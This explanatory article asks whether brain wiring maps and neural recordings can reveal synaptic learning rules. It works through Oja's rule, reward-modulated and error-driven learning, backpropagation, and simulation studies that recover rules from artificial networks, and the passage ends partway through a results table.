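# Can brain wiring maps and large-scale neural recordings reveal how the brain learns?

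## What a learning rule is, and how brains are mapped and recorded

Animals learn largely through physical changes at the contacts between their brain cells. Neuroscientists have mapped these contacts throughout the nervous system of a fruit fly and in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex (the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain). They can also record the activity of thousands of brain cells at once, and in some experiments about a million. The rules for how the contacts change are still mostly unknown. Whether maps and recordings can reveal these rules is mainly a question for neuroscience, but it also interests people who build artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting numbers that represent the contacts.

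### Neurons, synapses and plasticity

A neuron is a cell that collects signals through branches called dendrites and sends its own signal down a long, branching fibre called the axon. The signal is a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond, and the number of spikes per second is the neuron's firing rate. An axon influences another neuron at a junction called a synapse. Typically, a spike arriving there releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Researchers call the sending neuron presynaptic and the receiving neuron postsynaptic. Jain and Lichtman explain in *From Pixels to Minds* (2026) that many neurons have thousands of partners of each kind, often far away. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain, or in a piece of it, and the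 synapses between them.

Synapses differ in strength. Modellers reduce the strength of each to one number, the synaptic weight w, which corresponds to a parameter in an artificial network. In the simplest model, a neuron multiplies the firing rate of each input by the weight of its synapse, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed response function φ:

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

No single measurement gives w in a living brain. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (Tyulmankov, 2024) lists several stand-ins: the size of the dendritic spine (the small bulge on which many synapses sit), the number of receptors, and the size of the electrical response to a spike. A microscope can measure spine size in dead tissue, but measuring the electrical response requires a living cell.

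Plasticity is lasting change in synapses or neurons caused by activity or experience. Some synaptic changes fade within minutes, but those that matter for memory last hours, days or years. They include long-term potentiation, which strengthens a synapse, and long-term depression, which weakens it. Most neuroscientists regard these two processes as the main physical basis of learning. Tyulmankov cautions that while nobody disputes that plasticity happens, its connection to learning is less certain, because experimenters have trouble linking particular synaptic changes to changes in behaviour.

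### Three families of learning rule

A learning rule specifies how the weight of a synapse changes with activity and other signals. Its general form is

Δw = η · f(x, y, w, s)

where Δw is the change in the weight, η (the learning rate) sets the size of each step, x is presynaptic activity, y is postsynaptic activity, w is the current weight and s is a teaching signal, meaning any signal that tells neurons how to change. To propose a particular rule is to propose a particular f. Many rules leave out one or more of the four ingredients.

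Hebbian rules take their name from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a synapse strengthens when the first neuron repeatedly helps to fire the second. The simplest version is

Δw = η · x · y

Hebb's rule uses no teaching signal, but it lets the weights grow without limit. Oja's rule (1982) prevents this by adding a decay term that depends on the current weight, Δw = η · (x·y − y²·w). A neuron that follows Oja's rule ends up responding to the direction in which its inputs vary most, which is a useful summary of unlabeled data. Another variant, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, depends on the timing of individual spikes. The synapse strengthens if the presynaptic spike comes before the postsynaptic one and weakens if it comes after, and the effect shrinks exponentially as the interval grows.

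Reward-modulated rules multiply the Hebbian product by a third factor:

Δw = η · (r − r̄) · x · y

Here r is the reward the animal receives and r̄ is the reward it expected. A better result than expected strengthens the synapses that were active, and a worse one weakens them. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (2018) treats reward as one possible source of the third factor, along with surprise and attention. Neuromodulators such as dopamine probably carry the signal. The neurons that release them have axons that branch across large regions, so many synapses receive roughly the same signal at the same time. Because rewards often come late, these models usually add an eligibility trace, a temporary mark that joint activity leaves at a synapse. A later reward converts this mark into a lasting change.

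Error-driven rules compare what a neuron did with what it should have done. With y* as the target, the rule for a single layer of neurons is

Δw = η · x · (y* − y)

The perceptron, an artificial network from the 1950s, uses this rule, which requires a separate target for every output neuron. One long-standing proposal is that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, learns this way. Each of its large output neurons receives its own fibre, which could carry that neuron's target.

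The three families of learning rule can change a weight differently even when the activity of the two neurons is the same. If x and y both equal 1 and η is 0.1, the simple Hebbian rule adds 0.1 to the weight. With the same values, the reward-modulated rule subtracts 0.1 if the animal expected a reward of 1 and got nothing, and the error-driven rule leaves the weight unchanged if the target is also 1.

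### Credit assignment

The perceptron's rule works because each of its synapses feeds an output neuron directly. In a network with several layers between input and output, changing an early synapse alters everything downstream, and the effect on the final result is hard to predict. Working out which synapses should change, and in which direction, to improve behaviour is called credit assignment. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) compares it to working out which moves won or lost a game of chess. In chess the difficulty is delay, since the result comes long after the moves, and a brain has to cope with this as well as with the layered structure of its networks.

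Engineers solve the structural problem with backpropagation, the method behind nearly all current AI. The network first computes its output from an input. The algorithm then measures the error at the output, works backwards layer by layer to calculate each neuron's share of that error, and changes every weight accordingly:

Δwᵢⱼ = η · hⱼ · δᵢ, where δᵢ = φ′(zᵢ) · Σₖ wₖᵢ δₖ

In the first formula, hⱼ is the activity of the sending neuron j and δᵢ is the error share of the receiving neuron i. The second formula gives that share for a neuron below the output layer. It adds up the error shares δₖ of all the neurons that i feeds, each multiplied by the weight of the connection from i, and multiplies the total by φ′(zᵢ), the slope of neuron i's response at its current input zᵢ. For an output neuron, in the simplest case, the error share is the target minus the actual output.

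The first formula looks Hebbian because it multiplies a presynaptic quantity by a postsynaptic one. But in the second, δᵢ depends on weights and errors further downstream, and no known process makes these available at the synapse from j to i. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) lists this lack of a local error signal as one of three standard reasons to doubt that the cortex uses backpropagation. Another is that errors would have to travel back through connections with the same weights as the forward ones, and biological wiring has no obvious way to keep those weights matched. The third is that real neurons spike, and a spike has no well-defined slope to use in place of φ′.

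These objections apply more strongly to the exact algorithm than to approximations of it. Theorists have devised several approximations that use only signals a neuron might plausibly have, although Tyulmankov notes that these have scaled poorly to harder datasets and larger networks. Much of the disagreement is about the teaching signal. A single broadcast signal, like dopamine in the reward-modulated rule, is easy to deliver, but each synapse's own contribution becomes clear only over many trials. Specific error signals would make learning faster but would need extra wiring, which is one reason to look for them in a connectome.

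### The rule and the rest of the learning algorithm

A learning rule is one part of a learning algorithm, the whole procedure by which a network learns. Other parts are the architecture, which determines which neurons can connect to which, and the order in which the network receives its data. The algorithm also includes an objective, the quantity that learning increases or reduces, such as reward or prediction error. Engineers use backpropagation to train both image classifiers and networks that predict the next word, but the resulting networks have little in common because their objectives and data differ. The learned weights are the output of the algorithm. An engineer with a copy of a trained network's weights could run the network without knowing how it was trained.

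People concerned with AI care about this because brains learn with little energy and data. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a person learns to speak and reason from a small fraction of the text used to train a large language model. In the interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel called how the brain does this the "million-dollar question". If part of the answer is a learning rule, engineers might be able to use it without copying brain tissue, since a rule is mathematics and can run on a computer. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, suspects that the answer lies in the brain's objectives instead. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he argues that AI has largely mastered architectures and learning rules but neglected objectives, and that evolution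 may have built a great many of these into the brain. In the interview he calls this a hunch, and says that no one knows whether the cortex does something like backpropagation.

### How researchers map a brain

To map a brain, researchers flush it with chemicals that fix the tissue in place, remove it, and stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes stand out under an electron microscope. Because this requires a dead brain, each animal yields a map of only one moment. That map can't directly show Δw, the change in a synapse's strength between two moments.

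The next step is to slice the sample. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, far below the roughly 250 nanometres that an ordinary light microscope can resolve. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the necessary resolution at 10 to 20 nanometres. In one approach, a machine cuts the whole sample into sections some 30 to 100 nanometres thick and collects them on tape or a grid, and the microscope then images them one by one. In the other, the microscope images the top face of an intact block, a knife or an ion beam removes a very thin layer, and the cycle repeats. Ion beams can remove as little as 5 nanometres at a time, which gives finer detail in depth, but knives cover large areas faster.

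Software then aligns the images, and poor alignment is a leading cause of later mistakes. Neural networks trained on human-labelled examples identify which points in the stack belong to the same cell, and other networks find the synapses. This work must be very accurate, because an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images at a spacing of 20 nanometres, and a single mistake can cut it in two in the reconstruction.

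People correct these mistakes by proofreading. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, so real connections drop out of the map. A merge error joins two neurons into one, which adds false connections. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which has longer and more numerous branches. Newer AI tools are sharply reducing those times.

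Even a perfect map of this kind leaves out most of the chemistry. Electron microscope images are grey and contain little direct information about which neurotransmitter a neuron releases, which receptors are on the other side of the synapse, or which ion channels (the pores that control how readily a neuron fires) are in its membrane. Researchers often have to infer whether a synapse excites or inhibits, and they estimate its weight from its size. Jain and Lichtman also point out that neuromodulators can change how a whole circuit behaves without leaving any visible trace in its structure. This matters for the study of learning because neuromodulators are the most likely carriers of a broadcast teaching signal.

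Expansion microscopy recovers some of this missing chemistry. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water, and the tissue swells with it. Routine protocols enlarge it 4 to 16 times in each direction, and recent ones 40 times or more, which lets a light microscope resolve synapses. Fluorescent labels can then mark chosen proteins in colour, including those that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses. Some groups also give each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, a barcode, so that software could match two fragments of the same cell even where the tissue between them is damaged. Expansion microscopy is currently slower than electron microscopy. A 2025 method called LICONN imaged about 17 million points per second on a standard microscope, while the fastest electron microscopes effectively image 100 to 200 million. Faster light microscopes could narrow that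 gap.

### How researchers record living neurons

Electrodes measure voltage or current directly. In patch clamping, an experimenter seals a fine glass pipette onto the membrane of one neuron and takes more than 10,000 readings per second. With pipettes on two connected neurons, the experimenter can trigger a spike in one and measure the response in the other, which is as close as any method comes to measuring a synaptic weight directly. The recording usually lasts minutes or hours, and most such work uses brain slices in a dish. Electrode arrays implanted in living animals pick up spikes from hundreds to a few thousand neurons with millisecond precision, sometimes for months. Schons compares them to microphones hanging over a crowded conference room, because it is hard to tell which neuron fired. The arrays also damage tissue as they are inserted, and they record only nearby cells.

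Calcium imaging covers far more cells. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, and researchers engineer the neurons to make a protein that glows when it binds calcium. A microscope films the glow through a window in the skull. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons in mouse cortex, but the calcium signal is slow. One widely used sensor takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak brightness and 150 to fade by half, so several spikes can merge into one flash. Newer sensors brighten in under 10 milliseconds, but the microscope then limits the timing, because it typically scans a single plane 30 times a second and a stack of planes only 1 to 5 times. These recordings can show which neurons were active together, but they are poorly suited to testing a spike-timing rule, in which the order of two spikes a few milliseconds apart decides whether a synapse strengthens or weakens.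 Light also scatters in tissue, so standard microscopes can image less than a millimetre deep.

Voltage imaging uses sensors in the cell membrane that respond directly to voltage. It can capture single spikes, as well as smaller fluctuations that do not reach the threshold for a spike and that calcium sensors miss. But the signal is faint. A voltage change of 100 millivolts, about the size of a spike, changes the brightness by 2 to 50 per cent, whereas calcium signals can exceed 1,000 per cent. Experimenters compensate with stronger light, which harms the cells and usually limits a session to minutes.

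All these methods record the activity of neurons, the x and y of a learning rule. To measure the teaching signal, researchers have built similar glowing sensors for dopamine and about a dozen other neuromodulators and signalling peptides, a small part of the hundreds that brains use. To test whether one neuron drives another, they use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons fire or fall silent in response to light. The weights are the hardest quantity to track. Tyulmankov writes that following even one synapse over time is a challenge, and that only very recent experiments have begun to approach tracking many synapses in a behaving animal, together with the neurons that drive their changes.

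## Why the same wiring can result from different learning rules

A connectome shows what learning has produced in one animal at one moment. A researcher has to infer the learning rule from that result. Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who now works on AI safety and brain-like AI, doubts that this will work well for the cortex. He argues that, in machine-learning terms, measuring many cortical connections mainly means measuring trained parameters. Those measurements give only indirect information about how the brain trained them.

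Neuroscientists have already published a vast literature on the structure of the cortex, and Byrnes expects further wiring maps to help only slightly in understanding its learning algorithm. He expects more from maps of the innate circuits behind drives and rewards.

The underlying problem is underdetermination, which means that several explanations fit the same data equally well. Researchers have measured cases of it in artificial networks, but a single neuron with two inputs can show how it arises.

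### Two rules that end at the same weights

Let the neuron's output be y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and measure each input as a deviation from its average, so that it can be positive or negative. Each input has a variance of 2. The covariance between them is 1, which means that they tend to rise and fall together. In matrix form:

C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

Suppose first that the neuron follows Oja's rule, Δw = ηy(x − yw), where w and x now stand for both weights and both inputs. Over many inputs, the average change is

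η(Cw − (wᵀCw)w)

where wᵀCw is the variance of the output. If the weights start at (1, 0), then Cw is (2, 1) and the output variance is 2, so the average change is η(0, 1). The second weight grows because x₂ tends to be positive when the output is. The weights settle at (0.71, 0.71), where Cw is exactly three times w, the output variance is 3 and the average change is zero. From some starting points they settle at (−0.71, −0.71) instead, which gives the same output with the sign reversed.

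The neuron could instead use a cruder rule, random search. This rule holds the length of the weight vector at 1, nudges the weights in a random direction and measures the output variance over many inputs. It keeps the nudge if the variance rose and undoes it otherwise. At this length, the output variance is 2 + 2w₁w₂, which is 2 at (1, 0) and reaches its maximum of 3 when the weights are equal, again at (0.71, 0.71) or its mirror image. The variance has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck.

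Oja's rule is Hebbian and needs no teaching signal, while random search ignores the product of input and output and relies on a single evaluation signal sent to both synapses. Yet an anatomist could not tell from the final weights which rule had produced them, however precisely the weights were measured. The objective would also be uncertain, because a network that uses backpropagation to reconstruct the two inputs from y, sending y back out through the same two weights, also ends at (0.71, 0.71).

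An experimenter who can watch the neuron change has a much easier task. Present the single input x = (1, 0) to the trained neuron. The output is 0.71, and Oja's rule gives

Δw = η · 0.71 · [(1, 0) − 0.71 · (0.71, 0.71)] = η(0.35, −0.35)

Each time, the first synapse strengthens and the second weakens by the same amount. Under random search, the trial change is unrelated to the input, and the neuron soon undoes it because the variance is already at its maximum.

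Measuring the weights several times during learning would also help distinguish the two rules, though less decisively. The weights have an angle θ, which is 0° at (1, 0) and 45° at (0.71, 0.71). Under Oja's rule, the angle grows on average at a rate proportional to cos 2θ, so learning slows to half its initial speed by 30° and to about a sixth by 40°. Random search with nudges of a constant typical size advances at a steady average pace until it is very near the peak. Random search could still reproduce Oja's curve if the nudges shrank as the neuron improved, but that is an extra assumption, which further experiments could test.

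### A connectome as a set of constraints

Patel raised a similar objection in their interview. He said that people know a language model's architecture and training because they built it, whereas having a connectome is like having only the weights. Marblestone partly agreed, saying that the connectome more or less doesn't reveal the learning algorithm to someone who starts without hypotheses and hopes to simulate a brain from the bottom up.

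But neuroscientists do have hypotheses about how the brain learns. The cortex may or may not do something like backpropagation, and its learning rules may use only local signals or also global ones. Marblestone suggested treating the connectome as "a huge number of additional constraints" on which of these hypotheses can be right. He added that a map would settle many basic questions at once, such as whether the prefrontal cortex connects to auditory areas the same way it connects to visual ones. Researchers now have to study these questions in separate experiments, which takes far longer.

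Bayes' theorem makes his reply precise:

P(rule | wiring) ∝ P(wiring | rule) · P(rule)

Here P(rule) is how plausible the rule seemed before anyone looked at the map, and P(wiring | rule) is the probability that a brain using the rule would end up with the wiring in the map. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that the probabilities of all the candidate rules add up to 1, gives how plausible the rule is after seeing the map.

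In the two-input example, Oja's rule and random search lead to the same weights with the same probability, so the map doesn't change their relative plausibility. In a larger circuit, small differences could add up. Suppose one rule makes each of 100 independent features of the wiring 10 per cent more probable than a rival does. If all 100 features are present, they favour that rule by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000 to 1. This is why a huge number of constraints is attractive. But features that both rules make equally probable don't favour either rule, and features that tend to occur together provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

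A map could also nearly eliminate a rule. If a rule depends on a specific error signal for each neuron, a complete map without any route for that signal would make P(wiring | rule) very small. Finding a route would be weaker evidence for the rule, because the same connections might serve another purpose, such as directing attention.

### A trial on simulated connectomes

Klinger, Motta and colleagues (2021), in *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, tested the Bayesian approach on a computer. They collected seven proposed designs for the circuit of a barrel, a cluster of about 2,000 neurons in the part of mouse cortex that handles touch. The designs ranged from random wiring to layered networks, and one formed its connections through a spike-timing-dependent learning rule. The team adjusted each design to match previously measured connection rates.

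Their program generated artificial connectomes from every design and reduced each one to six statistics, including how often two connected neurons connect in both directions and how often a chain of five connections leads back to its starting point. It then checked which designs tended to produce statistics similar to those of a test connectome of unknown origin. It identified the right design more than 90 per cent of the time. It still did well with only a tenth of the connectome and an error rate of 25 per cent, provided it had a rough estimate of the error rate. Sampling neurons from the whole barrel worked much better than tracing every neuron in one corner of it.

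This is good evidence that wiring can be used to distinguish circuit designs, but weaker evidence that it can be used to distinguish learning rules, because only one of the seven designs included a learning rule. *Simulation-based inference for efficient identification of generative models in computational connectomics* applies a related method to real measurements from the rat's barrel cortex, with a model of more than 550,000 neurons. The "wiring rules" it narrows down predict which neurons connect, based on features such as their type, shape and position, but they do not describe how a synapse changes with activity.

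In a further test, Klinger and colleagues used backpropagation to train four networks to tell textures apart and four to memorise sequences, removing weak connections during training until the networks were about as sparse as real cortex. When they knew only which connections existed, they could barely tell the two groups apart. When they used the connection strengths to discard the weaker half, they could tell the groups apart with about 85 per cent accuracy. The strengths therefore held information about the task. Because all eight networks had learned by backpropagation, the test could not show whether strengths also hold information about the learning rule.

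### What the calculation has to assume

Bayes' theorem divides probability only among the candidate designs on the list. To test what happens when the correct design is missing, Klinger and colleagues removed it before running the program. The program concentrated the probability on one or two designs that resembled the missing one, rather than spreading it evenly over the remaining six. The team still found some value in the result because the designs given no probability were almost always those least like the true one, so a researcher could trust the eliminations more than the top-ranked design.

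There is a serious risk that a list of candidate learning rules will omit the one the brain uses. Marblestone told Patel that the neuroscientist György Buzsáki thinks concepts borrowed from psychology and AI will not match the brain's own basic operations, and that researchers must develop new ones by studying the brain itself. If Buzsáki is right, the true rule may be one that nobody has proposed. Marblestone would fund both approaches, but he guesses that reverse engineering with ideas from AI will more or less work.

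The calculation also requires knowledge of the architecture, the starting weights and the animal's experience, because P(wiring | rule) depends on all of them. To see why experience matters, suppose an anatomist finds the weights (0.71, −0.71) in the two-input neuron. If the inputs rise and fall together, as they did above, a rule that lowers the output variance would produce these weights, but Oja's rule would not. If one input tends to rise when the other falls, so that the covariance is −1, Oja's rule would produce them. An anatomist who does not know the inputs therefore cannot tell whether learning raised or lowered the neuron's output variance. Neurons in the cortex have thousands of inputs, and nobody has recorded all of a neuron's inputs over an animal's lifetime.

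The architecture is easier to recover because a wiring map shows much of it directly. But the map shows the architecture after development and learning have added and removed connections, and the starting weights can no longer be measured.

### Looking for the recipe instead of the weights

Marblestone's reply draws on an earlier proposal by Lillicrap and Kording in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can summarise them in a way that explains how it recognises a cat.

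Lillicrap and Kording argue that most of the information in a network's weights comes from the world, and that much of the world does not reduce to a few principles. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. No short formula generates such facts. When they wrote, engineers who tried to shrink networks trained on a standard collection of photographs could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and the shrunken networks were no easier for people to understand. Lillicrap and Kording therefore propose to explain both artificial networks and brains by their architecture, objective and learning rule.

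Lillicrap and Kording recommend that people who map brains concentrate on large-scale anatomy and recurring circuit patterns, which genes probably specify. They think each neuron's exact partners are probably learned. On this view, much of Byrnes's argument about individual weights holds, but maps are still useful.

In the two-input neuron, random search needs machinery that Oja's rule does not. Something has to measure the output variance over many inputs, compare it with the earlier value and send the result to both synapses. This machinery isn't visible in w₁ and w₂, but a map of the surrounding circuit might include it. A researcher choosing between learning rules would therefore do better to look for the machinery each rule requires than to measure the weights more precisely. However, some of this machinery may be chemical, and an electron microscope would miss most of that.

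### What the size of the genome rules out

One reason to expect genes to specify only general patterns is that the genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. Zador (2019) compares the genome's capacity with the size of the brain's wiring diagram in *A critique of pure learning*. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four and so carries 2 bits, for a total of about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity, even without recording the strength of each synapse.

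Very small nervous systems are an exception. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a complete table of which neuron connects to which would take at most 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. In mammals, the genome has to contain rules that generate the wiring instead.

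The genome's limited size rules out a blueprint that lists every synapse in a human cortex, but it narrows the list of learning rules very little. All the rules discussed here, from Oja's to backpropagation, take only a few lines of algebra. Innate objectives can be compact too. Patel observed that a reward function may need only one line of code, so a genome could hold a thousand of them without using much space. Genome size is therefore no reason to prefer one powerful learning rule to a large set of built-in objectives, or the reverse.

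The genome is too small to specify the billions of matching forward and backward weights that exact backpropagation needs. Any proposal that the cortex uses exact backpropagation therefore has to include a process that matches these weights during life.

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from innate structure, which compact wiring rules can generate, and that clever learning algorithms explain much less of it. He points to spiders, which are born ready to hunt, and colts, which walk within hours of birth. The arithmetic therefore does not show that experience supplies whatever the genome leaves out.

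Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether this is possible in an artificial network. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to classify handwritten digits, and a much smaller network, with about 2,000 parameters, to act as its genome. The small network received labels for two neurons and produced the weight of the connection between them. The team alternated between training the large network on digits and training the small one to reproduce its weights. Eventually, the small network could generate a large one that classified 94 per cent of new digits correctly without any training of its own. Ordinary training from random weights reached about 98 per cent.

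A description about 300 times shorter than the weights was therefore enough to pass on a working skill. This is far less than a 600,000-fold compression, and reading digits is an easy task. The result still matters for interpreting a connectome, because an orderly pattern in the wiring could come from a developmental programme shaped by evolution, without any learning during the animal's life. Development is thus a rival explanation to consider alongside the learning rules.

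### Measurements that would narrow the list

Byrnes's argument is strongest when a researcher has only one animal's final weights and knows little about what the animal experienced. Other kinds of data weaken the argument in different ways.

Adding molecular labels is closest to what mappers already do, since expansion microscopy can include them in a map. Marblestone cautioned in the interview with Patel that even a "molecularly annotated connectome" does not give the synaptic weights. But the labels could reveal some of the molecules that a learning rule requires. If one group of synapses had dopamine receptors nearby and another had none, a rule that depends on dopamine could act directly only on the first group. The labels would not show what dopamine does there, including whether it strengthens or weakens a synapse.

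Repeated snapshots supply the starting weights that a single map lacks. *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity* (Pogodin, Cornford and colleagues, 2023) shows how much difference these weights make. It examines how a synapse converts a signal to change into an actual change in size. Under standard gradient descent, which normally accompanies backpropagation, a given signal changes weak and strong synapses by the same amount. Under a multiplicative rule, it changes strong synapses more, and under a third possibility, called the 3-norm, it changes them less.

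The team compared these rules with spine sizes other researchers had measured by electron microscopy. They concluded that standard gradient descent could not account for the distribution of sizes. The multiplicative rule could, if the synapses had started at two distinct sizes. The 3-norm rule also fitted the data well, given a different mixture of starting sizes. A single snapshot of spine sizes was therefore compatible with two rules that make opposite predictions about strong synapses.

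Measuring synaptic weights before and after learning would distinguish the rules. Pogodin and colleagues proved that if learning changes the weights only slightly, the changes follow a bell curve when plotted on the right scale, which is logarithmic for the multiplicative rule. Researchers could therefore identify the rule by testing which of several scales gives the best bell curve. Under the conditions of the proof, the curve's shape does not depend on the task or the data, so they would not need to know what the animal had experienced. The method mostly identified the right rule in image-recognition networks that the team retrained on new pictures. However, it reveals only how a synapse responds to a teaching signal, not where the signal comes from or how the brain computes it.

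Recordings of activity add x and y, which should let researchers fit the function f in the general learning rule directly. But here too there is a trap. Neuroscientists often take Hebbian-looking changes as indirect evidence against error-driven learning. Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025), in *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning*, show that almost any rule can produce such changes if the weights also decay. Write each change as

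Δw = g − γw

where g is the contribution of the learning rule, whatever that may be, and γw is a small, steady shrinkage. Once learning has nearly levelled off, the average change is close to zero, so the average of g must be close to γw. A Hebbian rule would push the weights in the direction of the average of y·x. To see whether the two directions agree, multiply them together. Since y = w·x, the result is γ times the average of y², which is positive for any g at all.

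Koplow and colleagues trained small image-recognition networks by backpropagation and found that the agreement grew with the strength of the decay. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the agreement in one example was 0.93 with strong decay and 0.05 with none. The pattern appeared even with random update rules that produced no learning, and often long before learning had stopped. Strong noise had the opposite effect and made the changes look anti-Hebbian.

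The general proof concerns averages over all inputs. Rules that agree on average can still change synapses differently for a particular input, as Oja's rule and random search do when x = (1, 0). An experimenter who chooses the inputs and tracks the same synapses through each change can therefore test for differences that might not show up in a passive recording.

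## Tests on artificial networks whose learning rule is known

Nobody yet knows which learning rule the cortex uses, so a proposed rule cannot be checked against the true one. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the rule, records the network as it learns, and then tries to recover the rule from the recordings alone. The experimenter can also add noise or hide some neurons to find out when recovery starts to fail.

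### A microprocessor with complete data

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I computer. A team called Visual6502 had photographed a nearly identical chip under a microscope and traced every connection among its 3,510 transistors. The resulting map amounted to a complete connectome, accurate enough for a simulation of the chip to run old video games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

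An algorithm sorted the transistors by their connections into several types, some with recognisable roles, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Jonas and Kording then removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of 1,565 others had no effect. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but each of these transistors performs a small general operation, like part of an addition, that isn't specific to that game. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, yet none of these had a direct role in setting it. When the researchers compressed all 3,510 signals into six components, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. None of these analyses explained how the chip fetches and carries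 out an instruction.

A processor doesn't learn, so this study didn't test whether a learning rule can be recovered. It does support Marblestone's concession that a connectome reveals little to someone who starts without hypotheses, and it extends the point to complete recordings of activity. Jonas and Kording set their methods a hard task, because starting up a game involves many operations at once. They suggest removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. They also think a researcher who had guessed the right structure could test that guess fairly easily. Work on learning rules usually starts from such guesses.

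### Classifying rules from weights and activity

Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, compared several kinds of data from the same networks. They trained 1,056 networks to process images or sounds, using ten architectures and four learning rules. Two of the rules, gradient descent with momentum and Adam (which adapts the step size for each weight), were standard versions of backpropagation. The other two rules do not need matching forward and backward weights. Feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random connections, while information alignment gradually improves the backward connections, partly through Hebbian changes.

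During training, the team repeatedly measured each layer's weights, the activity of its units (artificial neurons) in response to test inputs, and how much its output changed when its input changed slightly. They reduced these measurements to 24 statistics, such as the median weight. They then trained a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples how to categorize new ones) to identify the learning rule from these statistics.

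With complete and noiseless data, the best classifier rarely confused the learning rules, and it did about equally well with each of the three kinds of measurement. Most of its mistakes were between the two versions of backpropagation. Accuracy fell only a little on architectures the classifier was not trained on. Networks trained with momentum and information alignment reached similar accuracy on photographs but were still easy to tell apart, so the classifier was not simply detecting how well a network had learned.

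A few measurements taken 25 epochs apart (an epoch is one pass through the training data) were as useful as many more taken 5 epochs apart. A classifier trained only on the early, middle or late third of learning did worse on the other two thirds.

To imitate real experiments, the team then added noise and hid most of the units. They also simplified the classifier's task to distinguishing feedback alignment from information alignment in a single architecture. Activity was the most robust measurement, and a few hundred units, about 0.003 per cent of the total, could be enough to separate the two rules. This is useful for experimenters because activity is much easier to record than synaptic weights. Weights were the most informative measurement when only a few points in time were available, but fairly small amounts of noise made them unreliable. The layer's response to small input changes was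 also fragile.

However, Nayebi and colleagues trained the classifier on networks whose learning rules they knew, and no one has a set of brains labelled by learning rule. They also left out purely Hebbian rules, because these often fail to train such deep networks. Koplow and colleagues found a similar weakness in a smaller network that used Oja's rule. It classified photographs poorly, and its weight changes did not resemble those of backpropagation. Poor performance is evidence against a rule, because a rule that cannot train a network to do what an animal learns to do, even with a suitable architecture, cannot fully explain how the animal learns.

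### Fitting the formula of a rule

A classifier can only choose from a list. Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, instead fit the formula itself. They write the unknown rule as a sum of simple terms, known as a truncated Taylor series:

Δw = Σ θₐᵦ꜀ · xᵃ · yᵇ · wᶜ

Here a, b and c can each be 0, 1 or 2, which gives 27 terms, and each coefficient θ sets how much its term contributes. Oja's rule is the case where the coefficient of x·y is 1, the coefficient of y²·w is −1, and the other 25 are zero. The team can also replace the sum with a small neural network, which allows more complicated formulas but is harder to interpret.

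The fitting then works as follows:

1. Start with coefficients close to zero and a simulated network with random weights.
2. Give the simulated network the same inputs that the real one received, and let the candidate rule change its weights at every time step.
3. Compare the activity of the simulated network with the recorded activity, over the whole course of learning.
4. Calculate how a small change in each coefficient would have altered the mismatch, adjust the coefficients to reduce it, and repeat from step 2.

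The fourth step uses backpropagation, but only as the analyst's tool. The rule that comes out can be of a completely different kind.

Mehta and colleagues tested this on a network with 100 inputs and 1,000 output neurons that learned by Oja's rule, using 50 runs of 50 time steps each. The coefficients of the rule's two terms approached their correct values, 1 and −1, and the others approached zero. The simulated weights also came to follow the true ones, although the method was fitted only to activity. The estimates stayed accurate when the team recorded half of the output neurons, but worsened as they added noise. When many neurons were missing and the noise was high, the method gave non-zero coefficients to terms that are not in Oja's rule.

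The team also tried to recover learning rules from behaviour alone. A small network with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output accepted or rejected simulated odours over 240 trials and sometimes received a reward. The method was given only the inputs, choices and rewards. The table shows how the neural-network version of the method performed on four rules. In the formulas, s is the reward signal. A score of 1 for weights or activity means a perfect match. The last column measures how much better the fitted model predicted the choices than a model that never learns.

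| True rule | Match to weights | Match to activity | Improvement in predicting choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| x·s | 0.85 | 0.96 | 65% |
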